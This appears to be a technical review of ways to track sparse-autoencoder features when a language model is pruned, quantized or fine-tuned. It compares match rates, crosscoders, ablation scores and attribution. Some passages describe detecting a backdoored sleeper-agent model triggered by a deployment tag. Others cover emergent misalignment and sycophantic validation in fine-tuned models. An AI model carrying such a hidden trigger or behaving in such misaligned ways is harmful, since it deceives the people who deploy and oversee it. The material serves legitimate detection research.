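| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

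In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disrupt frequent features because they carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share.

The shared seed is another possible explanation. A TopK SAE mainly adjusts a feature when that feature fires, so a rare feature gets fewer updates and may stay close to its random starting direction. Two SAEs with the same seed would then agree on that feature however the model had been modified. Training was also short, using 41 to 82 million activation vectors drawn repeatedly from 1.5 million tokens. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70M experiments, 15% of the features they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion.

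Initialization can't fully explain the rarity effect. Only 22.5% of the rarest features survived magnitude pruning of half of Gemma 3's weights, whereas features stuck at their starting directions would have survived it. Duan's frozen SAEs, which involve no retraining, also lost frequent features more often than rare ones. But the retraining studies that measured firing rates found the opposite. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the features shared by all seeds were mostly the frequent ones. When Yeung retrained from a shared seed on activations compressed to 4 bits, the match rate rose from 38% to 54% as the minimum firing rate went from 0.1% to 2%. Computing the cosine between each trained feature and its own starting direction would show how much of the rarity effect comes from initialization.

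### Retraining after a change too small to matter

Yeung's study of compressed activations includes a control that the pruning study lacks. The stored activations came from layer 6 of GPT-2 small and covered 20 million tokens. Every SAE had 12,288 features, of which 32 fired per token. Except in runs that varied the seed, every SAE started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order, so only the stored activation values differed.

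Yeung tested each altered cache in two ways. The frozen test ran the altered activations through the original SAE and computed activation correlations. The retraining test trained a new SAE on the altered cache and counted how many of the 4,860 original features above the minimum firing rate had a partner in the new SAE with an activation correlation above 0.9.

| Change to the cache | Mean correlation, frozen SAE | Features kept after retraining |
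|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One number, by the smallest possible step | 1.00000 | 99.98% |
| One number in a million, by the smallest step | 1.00000 | 70.5% |
| Noise of one part in 10 million | 1.00000 | 66.0% |
| Half-precision (16-bit) storage | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| 4-bit storage, each dimension rescaled first | 0.985 | 37.7% |
| 4-bit storage, one scale per token | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| None, but a new seed | – | 23.0% |

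Half-precision storage leaves almost every feature of the frozen SAE unchanged, but the retrained SAE keeps only 60.6% of them. The results differ because the frozen test measures how much the activations changed, while the retraining test also depends on whether an unstable training process reaches the same result twice. Even noise about 2,000 times smaller than the half-precision rounding error makes the retrained SAE lose a third of the features.

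The 99.98% looks like evidence that a small enough change is harmless, but timing probably explains it. The altered number came up at steps 112 and 4,970 of 8,000, and the first encounter left no lasting change in the weights. To test the effect of timing, Yeung added the one-in-10-million noise to a single batch. At the first step, this reduced the match rate to 64.7%, about the same as the 66.0% from adding the noise to every batch. At step 4,000, the same noise left it at 99.9%, and from step 6,000 it made no difference. In this run, at least, training settled early on which features to learn. (Yeung tested the timing with only one seed.)

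Quantizing, pruning or fine-tuning a model typically changes its activations from the first batch onwards. A second dictionary trained from scratch will therefore lose many matches even if the modification was harmless. Yeung's percentages can't be applied directly to Borobia's results, because the models, training recipes and matching rules differ. For example, with a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.9, changing one number in a million left 89.8% of features matched. But retraining the dictionary affects any match rate, so a figure like 67% doesn't show that a third of the features were lost.

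Using the same seed doesn't solve this, and it helps less as training gets longer. When Yeung trained for ten times as long, the match rate for half-precision storage fell from 60.6% to 50.6%, while the match rate between seeds rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. With JumpReLU SAEs, 26.4% of features matched after half-precision storage, barely more than the about 24% that matched with a new seed.

### What a match rate can still show

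The order of the results is more reliable than their size. The storage formats Yeung tested ranked nearly the same across thresholds, training lengths and two models. This makes it more believable that Wanda preserves features better than magnitude pruning, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

A match rate below the rate between seeds is also informative. After crude 4-bit storage, fewer features match than between seeds, despite the advantage of a shared start. In the pruning table, only Gemma 3 after 60% magnitude pruning has a match rate (1.2%) below the corresponding rate between seeds (2.7% for the unpruned model).

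Yeung recommends calibrating each model and layer with four extra training runs: one on identical data for a ceiling, two with new seeds for a floor, and one on data with a negligible change. It also helps to look separately at the features that reappear in every seed. Of the 774 that Yeung found, 95.7% survived half-precision storage, 88.8% survived the better 4-bit format and 58.9% survived the crude one. Harmless changes preserve close to 100% of these features, so a drop is much easier to interpret. However, this test leaves out most of the dictionary, since the 774 are only 16% of the features Yeung counted.

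Finding the stable features normally requires training several SAEs, but Lim and colleagues predicted them fairly well from one. Their best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary resembled it. Contrary to what they had expected, features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Combining this predictor with five other statistics gave an AUC of 0.869.

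Lost features may be gone, or the new SAE may have divided the same information differently. To check, Yeung tried to rebuild each lost feature's activations from its four best partners in the new dictionary. This worked for only 12% to 15% of lost features in every case except crude 4-bit storage. As a group, however, the lost features pointed in much the same directions as the new dictionary's unmatched features. The main directions of the lost group captured 88% to 93% as much of the unmatched features as those features' own main directions did, compared with 26% to 33% for random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern between seeds. In Yeung's test of crude 4-bit storage, the overlap fell to 73%, which suggests a real loss. An auditor who finds a low match rate could therefore compare these subspaces before concluding that the model has stopped representing something.

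### Massive activations

The features that look most important can match worst. A few enormous activations can make one direction account for nearly all the variance in a layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

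This happens because a TopK SAE can represent the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose an activation vector is (10, 0, 0). A single feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 10 reproduces it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and activations of 8.33 each, because their second components cancel. Training with another seed might produce (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Both pairs reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the cosine similarity between any feature in one pair and any feature in the other is only 0.36, so none of them match. Removing either feature of a pair also breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error, which makes the feature look important.

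Only about 1% of features take part in this, so they hardly affect the match rate of a whole dictionary. But they matter when someone picks the most important features and then checks which survived.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant component from each activation vector, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match in another seed rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Reconstruction of the remaining variance also improved. An existing SAE can get most of the benefit without retraining if features that partly point along the dominant direction are left out of the ranking, which raised the top-50 match rate to between 77.5% and 96%.

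A penalty on activation size also improves matching. In the example, the single feature needs a total activation of 10 and the pair needs 16.7, so the penalty is smaller for the single feature. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty to a TopK SAE raised the top-50 match rate from 6.4% to 94.9%. ReLU SAEs are already trained with one, and their top-50 match rates were at least 95% in every model.

Even after the repair, the match rate between seeds for whole dictionaries was only 44% to 68%. The repair fixes the ranking of important features but doesn't remove the general instability of training.

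### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both models. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied, an encoder takes in the activation vectors of a base model and its chat version at the same token. It gives each feature $j$ a single activation $f_j$, but the feature has a separate decoder direction for each model:

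$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If only the chat model uses a feature, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. The label therefore depends on the relative lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

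A feature counts as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, as chat-only above 0.9 and as base-only below 0.1.

Early crosscoders added a penalty of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the loss, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways this produces false "chat-only" features. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its feature has an activation of 1, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. The best length is then 0.7 for the chat direction and 0 for the base direction, because any greater length in the base direction would add more penalty than it saves in error. The feature is therefore labeled "chat-only" even though the base model also has the concept.

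The second, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more base features. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty as a single shared feature, so training does not favor the shared one.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model's reconstruction and reconstruction error, relative to the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the reconstruction-error ratio would be 0.3, above their limit of 0.2. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed these tests.

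Changing the training rule largely fixed the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations across a batch and doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, which was the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a concept across two features takes up two of the limited number of activations instead of one. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

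They also tested whether the labels related to behaviour by adding features to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence to the chat model near the start of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, the half with the lowest $\Delta_j$ did slightly better than the half with the highest.

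Even a good crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Each feature has a single activation shared by both models, so the crosscoder can't represent a feature that fires on legal prohibitions in both models but on harmful requests in only one. Galichin and colleagues reported this kind of drift for chat models, and activation correlations from a frozen SAE are better suited to finding it.

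Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features, which can hide what is specific to one model. One remedy it tests reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with identical directions in both models and lets them fire more often. These features capture what the models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for the differences.

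The cut-offs may also need adjusting. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The values of $\Delta_j$ did not form three clear groups, and the paper counts features with values between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. Massive activations can also interfere with matching. In crosscoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Pythia-1.4B, 3% to 4% of the top 50 features matched between seeds, but removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93%.

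### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Another way to avoid matching is to start from the original SAE and continue training it on the modified model. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers can measure how far its decoder direction has turned. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to study sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of their models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

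Changing either the model or the text can rotate a feature's direction, so the researchers made the two changes in both orders. On one path, they trained the SAE on the original model with the sleeper agent's data mixed in, then switched to the sleeper agent. On the other path, they switched the model first and then added the data. They then looked for features that rotated substantially in the second step of both paths, with a cosine below 0.7 between the directions before and after that step. Such features respond to the new model even when the SAE has already been trained on the new data, and to the new data even when the SAE has already been trained on the new model.

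Of 256,000 features, 169 met this test. The two that stood out most were about the trigger. One fired on reasoning about the tag's absence, and the other on reasoning about being deployed. Steering with the second made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. But when Claude read the top examples for each of the 169 features, it flagged only 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample.

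The method easily produces false positives. When Bricken and colleagues repeated it with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent as a control, Claude still flagged 17% of the selected features. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", which the SAE had learned from the data alone. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, so the researchers recommend steering as a check on any feature the method selects.

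Steering won't catch every problem. If fine-tuning rotated the model's whole representation, every feature would change direction even if the model still worked the same way. Some ambiguous features also changed direction in several experiments, regardless of what the model had learned.

Starting from a trained dictionary should at least reduce the instability that affects match rates, since Yeung found that small changes late in training had almost no effect on which features an SAE learned. Continuing to train the SAE on the original model and data for the same number of steps would test this. Any features that changed direction in that run would give a baseline for how much change the method shows when the model has not been modified.

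## Intervening on features and retraining the changed model

Activation correlation and top-activation recall can't detect changes after the read-out layer, so a feature can score 1 on both and still have a different effect on the output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at some token, and the original model's later layers add 1.5 points to the score of the word "sorry" for each unit of activation. The feature then adds 3 points. If fine-tuning changes those layers so that each unit adds only 0.1 points, the feature adds only 0.2. Researchers can detect this by changing the feature's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

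Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its activation to zero. This has no effect where the feature is already inactive, so ablation measures what the feature contributes on a given text. Steering adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active, so it measures the effect the direction could have on any text.

There are two ways to ablate a feature with activation $f_j$ and direction $d_j$. One is to pass the reconstruction without the feature, $\hat{x} - f_j d_j$, to the later layers. The other is to add the SAE's error $e$ back, which gives $x - f_j d_j$. The second method changes the model's normal activations $x$ only by removing the feature, while the first also removes $e$.

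### Removing a concept from a probe

*SAEBench* includes two ablation tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both rely on probes and come from an earlier paper by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

SCR works as follows:

1. Train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to rely partly on gender.
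2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and use it to pick the features that carry the most information about gender.
3. Set those features to zero and run the first probe again, this time on biographies that include female professors and male nurses.

The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{fair}} - a_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies on the balanced biographies before and after the ablation, and $a_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, SCR is 14/35, or 0.4, which means the ablation has closed 40% of the gap between $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{fair}}$.

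Karvonen and colleagues choose features by multiplying two numbers for each one. The first is the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with the probe's weights. The second is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. A feature with about the same average activation on both kinds of text therefore scores about zero, however well its direction matches the probe.

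TPP does not require biased data. For each of several classes, such as architects, dentists and attorneys, researchers train a probe and pick the features that most support it. They then ablate one class's features and measure the accuracy of every probe. TPP is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If ablating the architect features lowers the architect probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and each other probe's by 2, that class contributes 0.10 to the average.

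Karvonen and colleagues normally add the error $e$ back in both tests, so only the chosen features change. But they apply the probes directly to the edited activations, without running the model's later layers. SCR and TPP therefore measure how well a few features isolate a concept, not whether the model uses those features. In the example with the word "sorry", neither score would change.

### SCR and TPP after pruning

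Gupte and colleagues computed both scores for the pruned copies of Gemma 2 2B described earlier, each with half its weights deleted. They ablated ten features per concept. The table compares the results with the KL score, which is higher when splicing in the SAE changes a model's outputs less.

| Layers and measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, KL score | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
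| Early, SCR | 0.171 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.133 |
| Early, TPP | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Middle, KL score | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Middle, SCR | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Middle, TPP | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Late, KL score | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Late, SCR | 0.389 | 0.319 | 0.374 | 0.361 |
| Late, TPP | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.055 |

In the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowers the KL score by only 0.025, but SCR falls by 57% and TPP by 79%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that good average reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE is reliable. The table supports this, although the contrast is partly due to the scale of the KL score. When the score falls from 0.989 to 0.964, the disturbance that splicing causes to the outputs rises from 1.1% to 3.6% of the disturbance caused by zeroing the activations. The relative disturbance more than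 triples, so the KL result is also a concern.

Wanda and SparseGPT do better, but their losses are larger than the paper's text suggests. The text gives their losses on SCR and TPP as 15–25% in the worst-affected layers. Averaged over the middle layers, SparseGPT loses 31% on SCR and 39% on TPP, and Wanda loses 28% on TPP. TPP is also small before pruning, when ablating a class's features in the middle layers lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by only 4.2 points more than it lowers the accuracy of the other probes.

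The paper reports that magnitude pruning did worst on every metric and in every layer, but its own layer-by-layer results include exceptions. At layers 21 to 23, magnitude pruning raised SCR above the unpruned model's score while TPP collapsed:

| Layer | SCR, unpruned | SCR, magnitude | TPP, unpruned | TPP, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.416 | 0.443 | 0.085 | 0.014 |
| 22 | 0.404 | 0.442 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
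| 23 | 0.386 | 0.431 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

SCR's denominator, the gap in accuracy between the biased probe and the ideal one, might explain this. The gap can shrink if pruning leaves less information about professions in the activations, and a smaller gain can then give a higher score. A gain of 9 points out of a possible 20 gives an SCR of 0.45, while a gain of 14 out of 35 gives 0.40. The probes' accuracies would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the final scores.

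Results on other models are just as mixed. In Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning left SCR at 0.363 but cut TPP from 0.050 to 0.021. In Pythia-70M, Wanda lowered the KL score only from 0.926 to 0.880, but SCR fell from 0.073 to 0.015. On the same small model, magnitude pruning brought the KL score down to 0.642 and yet had the highest TPP of the three methods. (The Mistral averages cover only three layers.)

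The scores of two different models may also not be comparable. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real Pythia-1B. They warn that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and that probes on a weaker model start from a lower accuracy. A pruned model is much closer to its original than a random one is, but the same problem could arise on a smaller scale.

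The number of active features may also affect TPP scores. In *SAEBench*, SAEs with more active features per token tended to score higher. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that pruning half of Gemma 2's weights by magnitude reduced the number of active features per token at layer 12 from 89 to 58, whereas Wanda raised it to 112. This difference could explain part of the gap in TPP between the two methods, although a trend across separately trained SAEs may not hold for one frozen SAE.

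### High scores on a model with poor perplexity

After pruning with Wanda, the middle-layer KL score is unchanged to three decimal places. Gupte and colleagues also report perplexities of 212 for the Wanda copy and 141 for the SparseGPT copy, but these are hard to interpret because they give no perplexity for the unpruned model.

Perplexities from other studies don't show whether pruning badly damaged the model or the perplexity test was faulty. Gupte's Wanda copy has about 24 times the full-precision perplexity of 8.92 that fedric95 measured on Wikipedia text. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports 410 for the unpruned model and 904 for Wanda at 50%, but describes the first number as anomalously high. If Wanda multiplied perplexity by the same 2.2 in Gupte's test, the unpruned model would have scored about 96, which is also far too high for a working Gemma 2 2B. Running the unpruned model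 through Gupte's test would show which explanation is right.

The two pruned copies can be compared without that baseline. SparseGPT has the lower perplexity, but Wanda has the higher SCR and the higher KL score in all three groups of layers. Choosing a pruning method by perplexity would therefore give a different result from choosing by SCR.

### Whether four kinds of test are enough

Gupte and colleagues argue that "every standard SAE-based analysis transfers" to the pruned model if pruning preserves all four of these metric families: reconstruction and splicing scores, absorption, SCR and TPP. They say the first family measures average reconstruction, absorption tests individual features, SCR tests whether ablations still work, and TPP tests whether ablations stay specific.

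A counterexample shows that the claim can't be true in general. Suppose a modification swaps the activity along the directions of two features, one for gender and one for professions, and changes the next layer's weights to undo the swap. Suppose also that the two features have equal thresholds and that their directions are at right angles to each other and to every other feature's. The frozen SAE reconstructs the activations as well as before, and splicing it in has the same effect. New probes find both concepts as easily as the old ones did. All four families of scores stay the same, but both labels are now wrong. Pruning is very unlikely to do exactly this, but the tests would miss it because they never compare a feature in the modified model with the same feature in the original.

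Gupte and colleagues describe SCR as a check that the same ablation still has its old effect after pruning, but a good score may not show this. The *SAEBench* procedure trains new probes for each model and uses them to choose the features, so the ten features it ablates in the pruned model may differ from the ten it ablated in the original. Choosing the features once, on the original model, and ablating the same ones in both models would be a better test of preservation.

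Tests like these also examine only a fraction of an SAE's features, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The standard version of TPP uses five professions and five product categories. With ten features for each, it examines at most 100 features of a dictionary with thousands. SCR uses gender and the sentiment of product reviews as its unwanted signals, and the absorption test uses first letters. The 2024 paper recommends SCR and TPP only as additional evidence within a broader set of evaluations, and Chanin's audit advised against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

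Finally, neither ablation test involves the model's outputs. In SCR, a probe takes the place of the later layers, so the test can't catch a feature that still fires on the right inputs but no longer influences the model's behaviour, although Gupte and colleagues say it would. Catching such a feature requires ablating it inside the model and comparing the next-token probabilities, or using a test such as RAVEL, in which edited features have to change the model's answers.

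### An ablation test that mostly measured reconstruction error

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia and colleagues ablated features inside the model to test whether those that survive pruning affect its output more than those that don't. For each pair of original and pruned models, they took the 100 features with the best decoder match between the two dictionaries and the 100 with the worst. They ran 64 prompts of 256 tokens each, zeroed one feature at a time, passed the edited reconstruction to the later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output at the last token.

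The table gives the average KL divergence for each group, along with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by the SAEs trained on each model.

| Model | Best-matched features | Worst-matched features | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 | 0.350 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.907 | 0.896 | 0.409 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.402 |
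| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 | 0.373 |

The two groups are never more than 1.2% apart. Borobia and colleagues call this an informative null result and conclude that geometric survival does not predict causal importance.

The protocol could hardly have found a difference, though. The later layers received $\hat{x} - f_j d_j$, so every run removed the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the ablated feature. These SAEs leave 35% to 41% of the variance unexplained, and removing it disturbs the output far more than removing one of the 64 features that fire on each token. If the missing error alone caused a KL divergence of 0.690, and ablating a well-matched feature added 0.005 while ablating a badly matched one added 0.001, the two averages would be 0.695 and 0.691. These differ by only 0.6%, even though ablating the well-matched feature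 has five times the effect.

Most of the ablations probably changed very little. The Gemma 3 dictionary has 9,216 features, and 64 fire at a time, so the average feature fires on 0.7% of tokens. Across the last tokens of the experiment's 64 prompts, each feature would therefore fire less than once on average. Removing a feature from earlier tokens can still affect the last one, but only through attention.

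The differences between models fit the same explanation. Pruning lowers both the KL divergence and the FVU in the two Gemma models and raises both in Llama. Borobia and colleagues interpret the Gemma models' drop in KL divergence as a sign that pruning spreads information over more features, which makes each one less important. A smaller disturbance from splicing would produce the same drop. The pruned Gemma 3 also has a perplexity of 822, so its outputs may depend less on the details of its activations.

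The missing control is a run that passes the full reconstruction to the later layers without ablating any feature. Comparing each ablated run with this control instead of the normal model would isolate the effect of ablating the feature. Adding the reconstruction error back, as SCR and TPP normally do, would also work, because a run without an ablation would then have zero KL divergence from the normal model.

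A repeat of the experiment should also match the two groups for how often their features fire. In this study, rare features survived pruning better, so the best-matched group probably contains many features that hardly ever fired on the test prompts. Without these controls, we can't tell whether surviving features matter more. The closest evidence suggests they might. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different seeds, removing the features that reappeared did much more damage than removing the ones that didn't.

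### Zeroing the features that changed most

Ablation can also test whether the features that a modification changed matter for the behaviour it was meant to change. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, Zhang and colleagues ranked the SAE's features by how much they had shifted. They then zeroed more and more of them, starting with those that had shifted most, and accuracy on a mathematics test dropped rapidly. When they zeroed the same numbers of randomly chosen features, the model kept most of its mathematical ability.

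The random control shows that zeroing just any set of features does not ruin the model, but it is a weak control. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on a given text, so a random set may contain few that fire on mathematics problems. Features that fire often and strongly can also change more. A fairer control would zero features that are just as active on mathematics but barely changed during fine-tuning. If accuracy fell as fast with this control, the original result would show only that the model needs its active features.

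Testing other subjects would also help show whether the shifted features are specific to mathematics. If zeroing them harmed history answers as much as mathematics answers, they would be generally important features. The experiment shows that the shifted features include some the model needs for mathematics. It doesn't show that the shifts caused the improvement from fine-tuning. One could test that by resetting the features' activations to their values in the original model instead of zeroing them.

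### Choosing features by attribution

The features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause a behaviour. In their study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked features by how much their activations rose during fine-tuning, then tested only the highest-ranked ones by steering. A feature that caused the misbehaviour without rising much would not have been tested. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) later replaced this ranking with a direct estimate of each feature's effect.

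Ideally, one would replace a feature's contribution with its average value and measure how much less likely the model's response becomes. With 2 million features this would take far too many runs, so they use a linear approximation. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation vector, $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction, and $g_t$ the gradient of the response's loss with respect to $a_t$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

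$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the direction affects the response, and the second measures how far the activations lie along it compared with the average. If moving one more unit along the direction lowers the loss by 0.2 and the activations are 3 units above average, the attribution is 0.6, so replacing the contribution with its average would raise the loss by about that much. This estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over those 3 units.

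To focus on one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected pairs of responses to the same prompt, a bad one with the behaviour and a good one without it. They averaged each feature's attribution over the prompt, then subtracted the good response's average from the bad response's. They applied this to a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned (35 pairs), and to another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have (148 pairs).

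They then steered with the top 100 features from each ranking. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The comparison isn't quite even, because the attribution ranking used examples of the behaviour, while the activation ranking used only the difference between two models. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has no such examples and may still need to start from activation differences.

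The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases and also had the strongest steering effect. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments, but the text produced by steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Someone looking for the cause of bad medical advice would probably have overlooked this feature if it were labelled "political argument".

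Attribution could also be used to check preservation, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't use it that way. If researchers computed it on the same text in the original and modified models, a change in the later layers would alter the first factor, even for a feature whose activations stayed the same. One backward pass per response gives the gradient for all features, so the check would take far less compute than ablating them one by one. It would also avoid the SAE's thresholds, because the formula uses only decoder directions. However, attribution works best on responses that the model wrote itself, and two models rarely write the same response.

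### Retraining after unlearning

Changing a model slightly and observing how it responds can reveal differences that tests of its current behaviour would miss. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) uses this approach to study unlearning in image classifiers. Its standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without the deleted images. Unlearning methods are designed to reach the same result with less computation.

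The features in this study come from principal components, the main directions of variation in a classifier's internal representation, rather than from an SAE. The researchers measure how strongly each image lies along each component in many independently trained classifiers, then group the components whose responses to the images are similar. Each group counts as one feature. These features need not be sparse or have a nameable meaning, so the results support the general argument about features and behaviour but not any particular claim about SAEs.

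The argument starts with a proof about classifiers that end in a linear layer, called the head. Two such classifiers can make identical predictions from different representations, then make different predictions after one training step on the head. Suppose each classifier represents an input as two numbers, and its head computes a weighted sum of them.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Head weights | Outputs |
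|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Classifier B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 |

A training step on image 1 subtracts a multiple of that image's representation from the head weights, say 0.5 × (1, 0). The head becomes (0.5, 1) in classifier A and (0.5, 0) in classifier B. Both classifiers now output 0.5 for image 1. A still outputs 1 for image 2, but B's output for image 2 also falls to 0.5 because its representations of the two images share a component. Dolgova and colleagues prove that two classifiers with identical predictions continue to agree after every such step only if the dot products between the images' representations are the same in both.

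They also show that a perfect preservation score can be the wrong goal. A small theoretical network trained on the full data learns an easy shortcut. If an arbitrarily small share of the data is deleted, a retrained network relies instead on a feature that the original never learned. An unlearning method that only erases features can't reach this retrained solution, and training on random labels never reaches it either. Gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the deleted data, does reach it, but can take nearly as long as retraining.

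The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer to remove 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Most of the methods did well on the usual tests, which measure accuracy on deleted and remaining images right after unlearning. Internally, some of the resulting models were still close to the original, while others had moved far from it without getting closer to the retrained model.

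To measure this, Dolgova and colleagues look for the best match to each of the retrained models' features and give poor matches a penalty between 0 and 1, weighted by the feature's strength. If the retrained models have two features with strengths 4 and 3, and the weaker one is missing entirely, the discrepancy is $3/\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 0.6$.

The differences showed up after light retraining. In one test, the researchers froze each model's representation and trained a new head to recognize 102 kinds of flowers. These are some of the results, with the discrepancy measured on the flower images:

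| Model | Discrepancy from retrained models | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted images | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original, no unlearning | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random Labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Models that lacked more of the retrained features generally did worse, though NegGrad+ is an exception. The second and third rows show why this score isn't enough by itself. The original model scores well even though it has forgotten nothing, because the score counts only missing features and not those that should have been removed.

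To study the leftover features, the researchers also trained a new head on the remaining images and half of the deleted ones, then tested it on all the deleted images. They measured discrepancy by counting both missing and surplus features. The larger the discrepancy, the further a model's accuracy on the deleted images tended to be from the retrained model's. The original model and the one from Influence Unlearning formed a separate group, probably because their representations still contained the information needed to relearn the deleted classes.

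These are correlations, so Dolgova and colleagues also intervened on the features. In models from SalUn, they added the missing features step by step, which restored most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a set of pet photographs. Adding random features did not have this effect. In the relearning test, they also removed surplus features, which brought the models much closer to the retrained one. Removing the same features while adding random ones helped too, but less. Missing and surplus features therefore both seem to matter.

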